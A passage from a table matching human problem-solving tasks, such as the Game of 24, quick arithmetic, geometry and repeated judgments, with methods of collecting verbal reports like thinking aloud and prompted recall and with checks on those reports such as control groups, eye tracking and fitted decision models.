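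| Puzzles with many possible moves, such as the Game of 24 | Thinking aloud, with a log of actions | A silent control group, and a comparison of spoken moves with the log |
| Quick arithmetic with several possible methods | A short report straight after each problem | Solution times, with a prediction for each method made in advance |
| Spatial problems, such as geometry | Silent work, then an immediate report with a replay | A control group that doesn't expect to report, and a record of eye movements or drawing |
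| Practised expert skills | Thinking aloud on unfamiliar cases, then prompted recall, marked separately | A video of the actions, and a check of whether learners can follow the steps |
| Repeated judgments, such as choosing homes or labeling steps | What mattered and how the person combined it, reported after many decisions | Models fitted to the decisions, outside observers' guesses, and predictions of new decisions |
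| Single judgments without checkable steps, such as choosing a research project | Thoughts voiced before the verdict, then a stated reason | Predictions of later judgments, and an experiment that varies a possible hidden influence |
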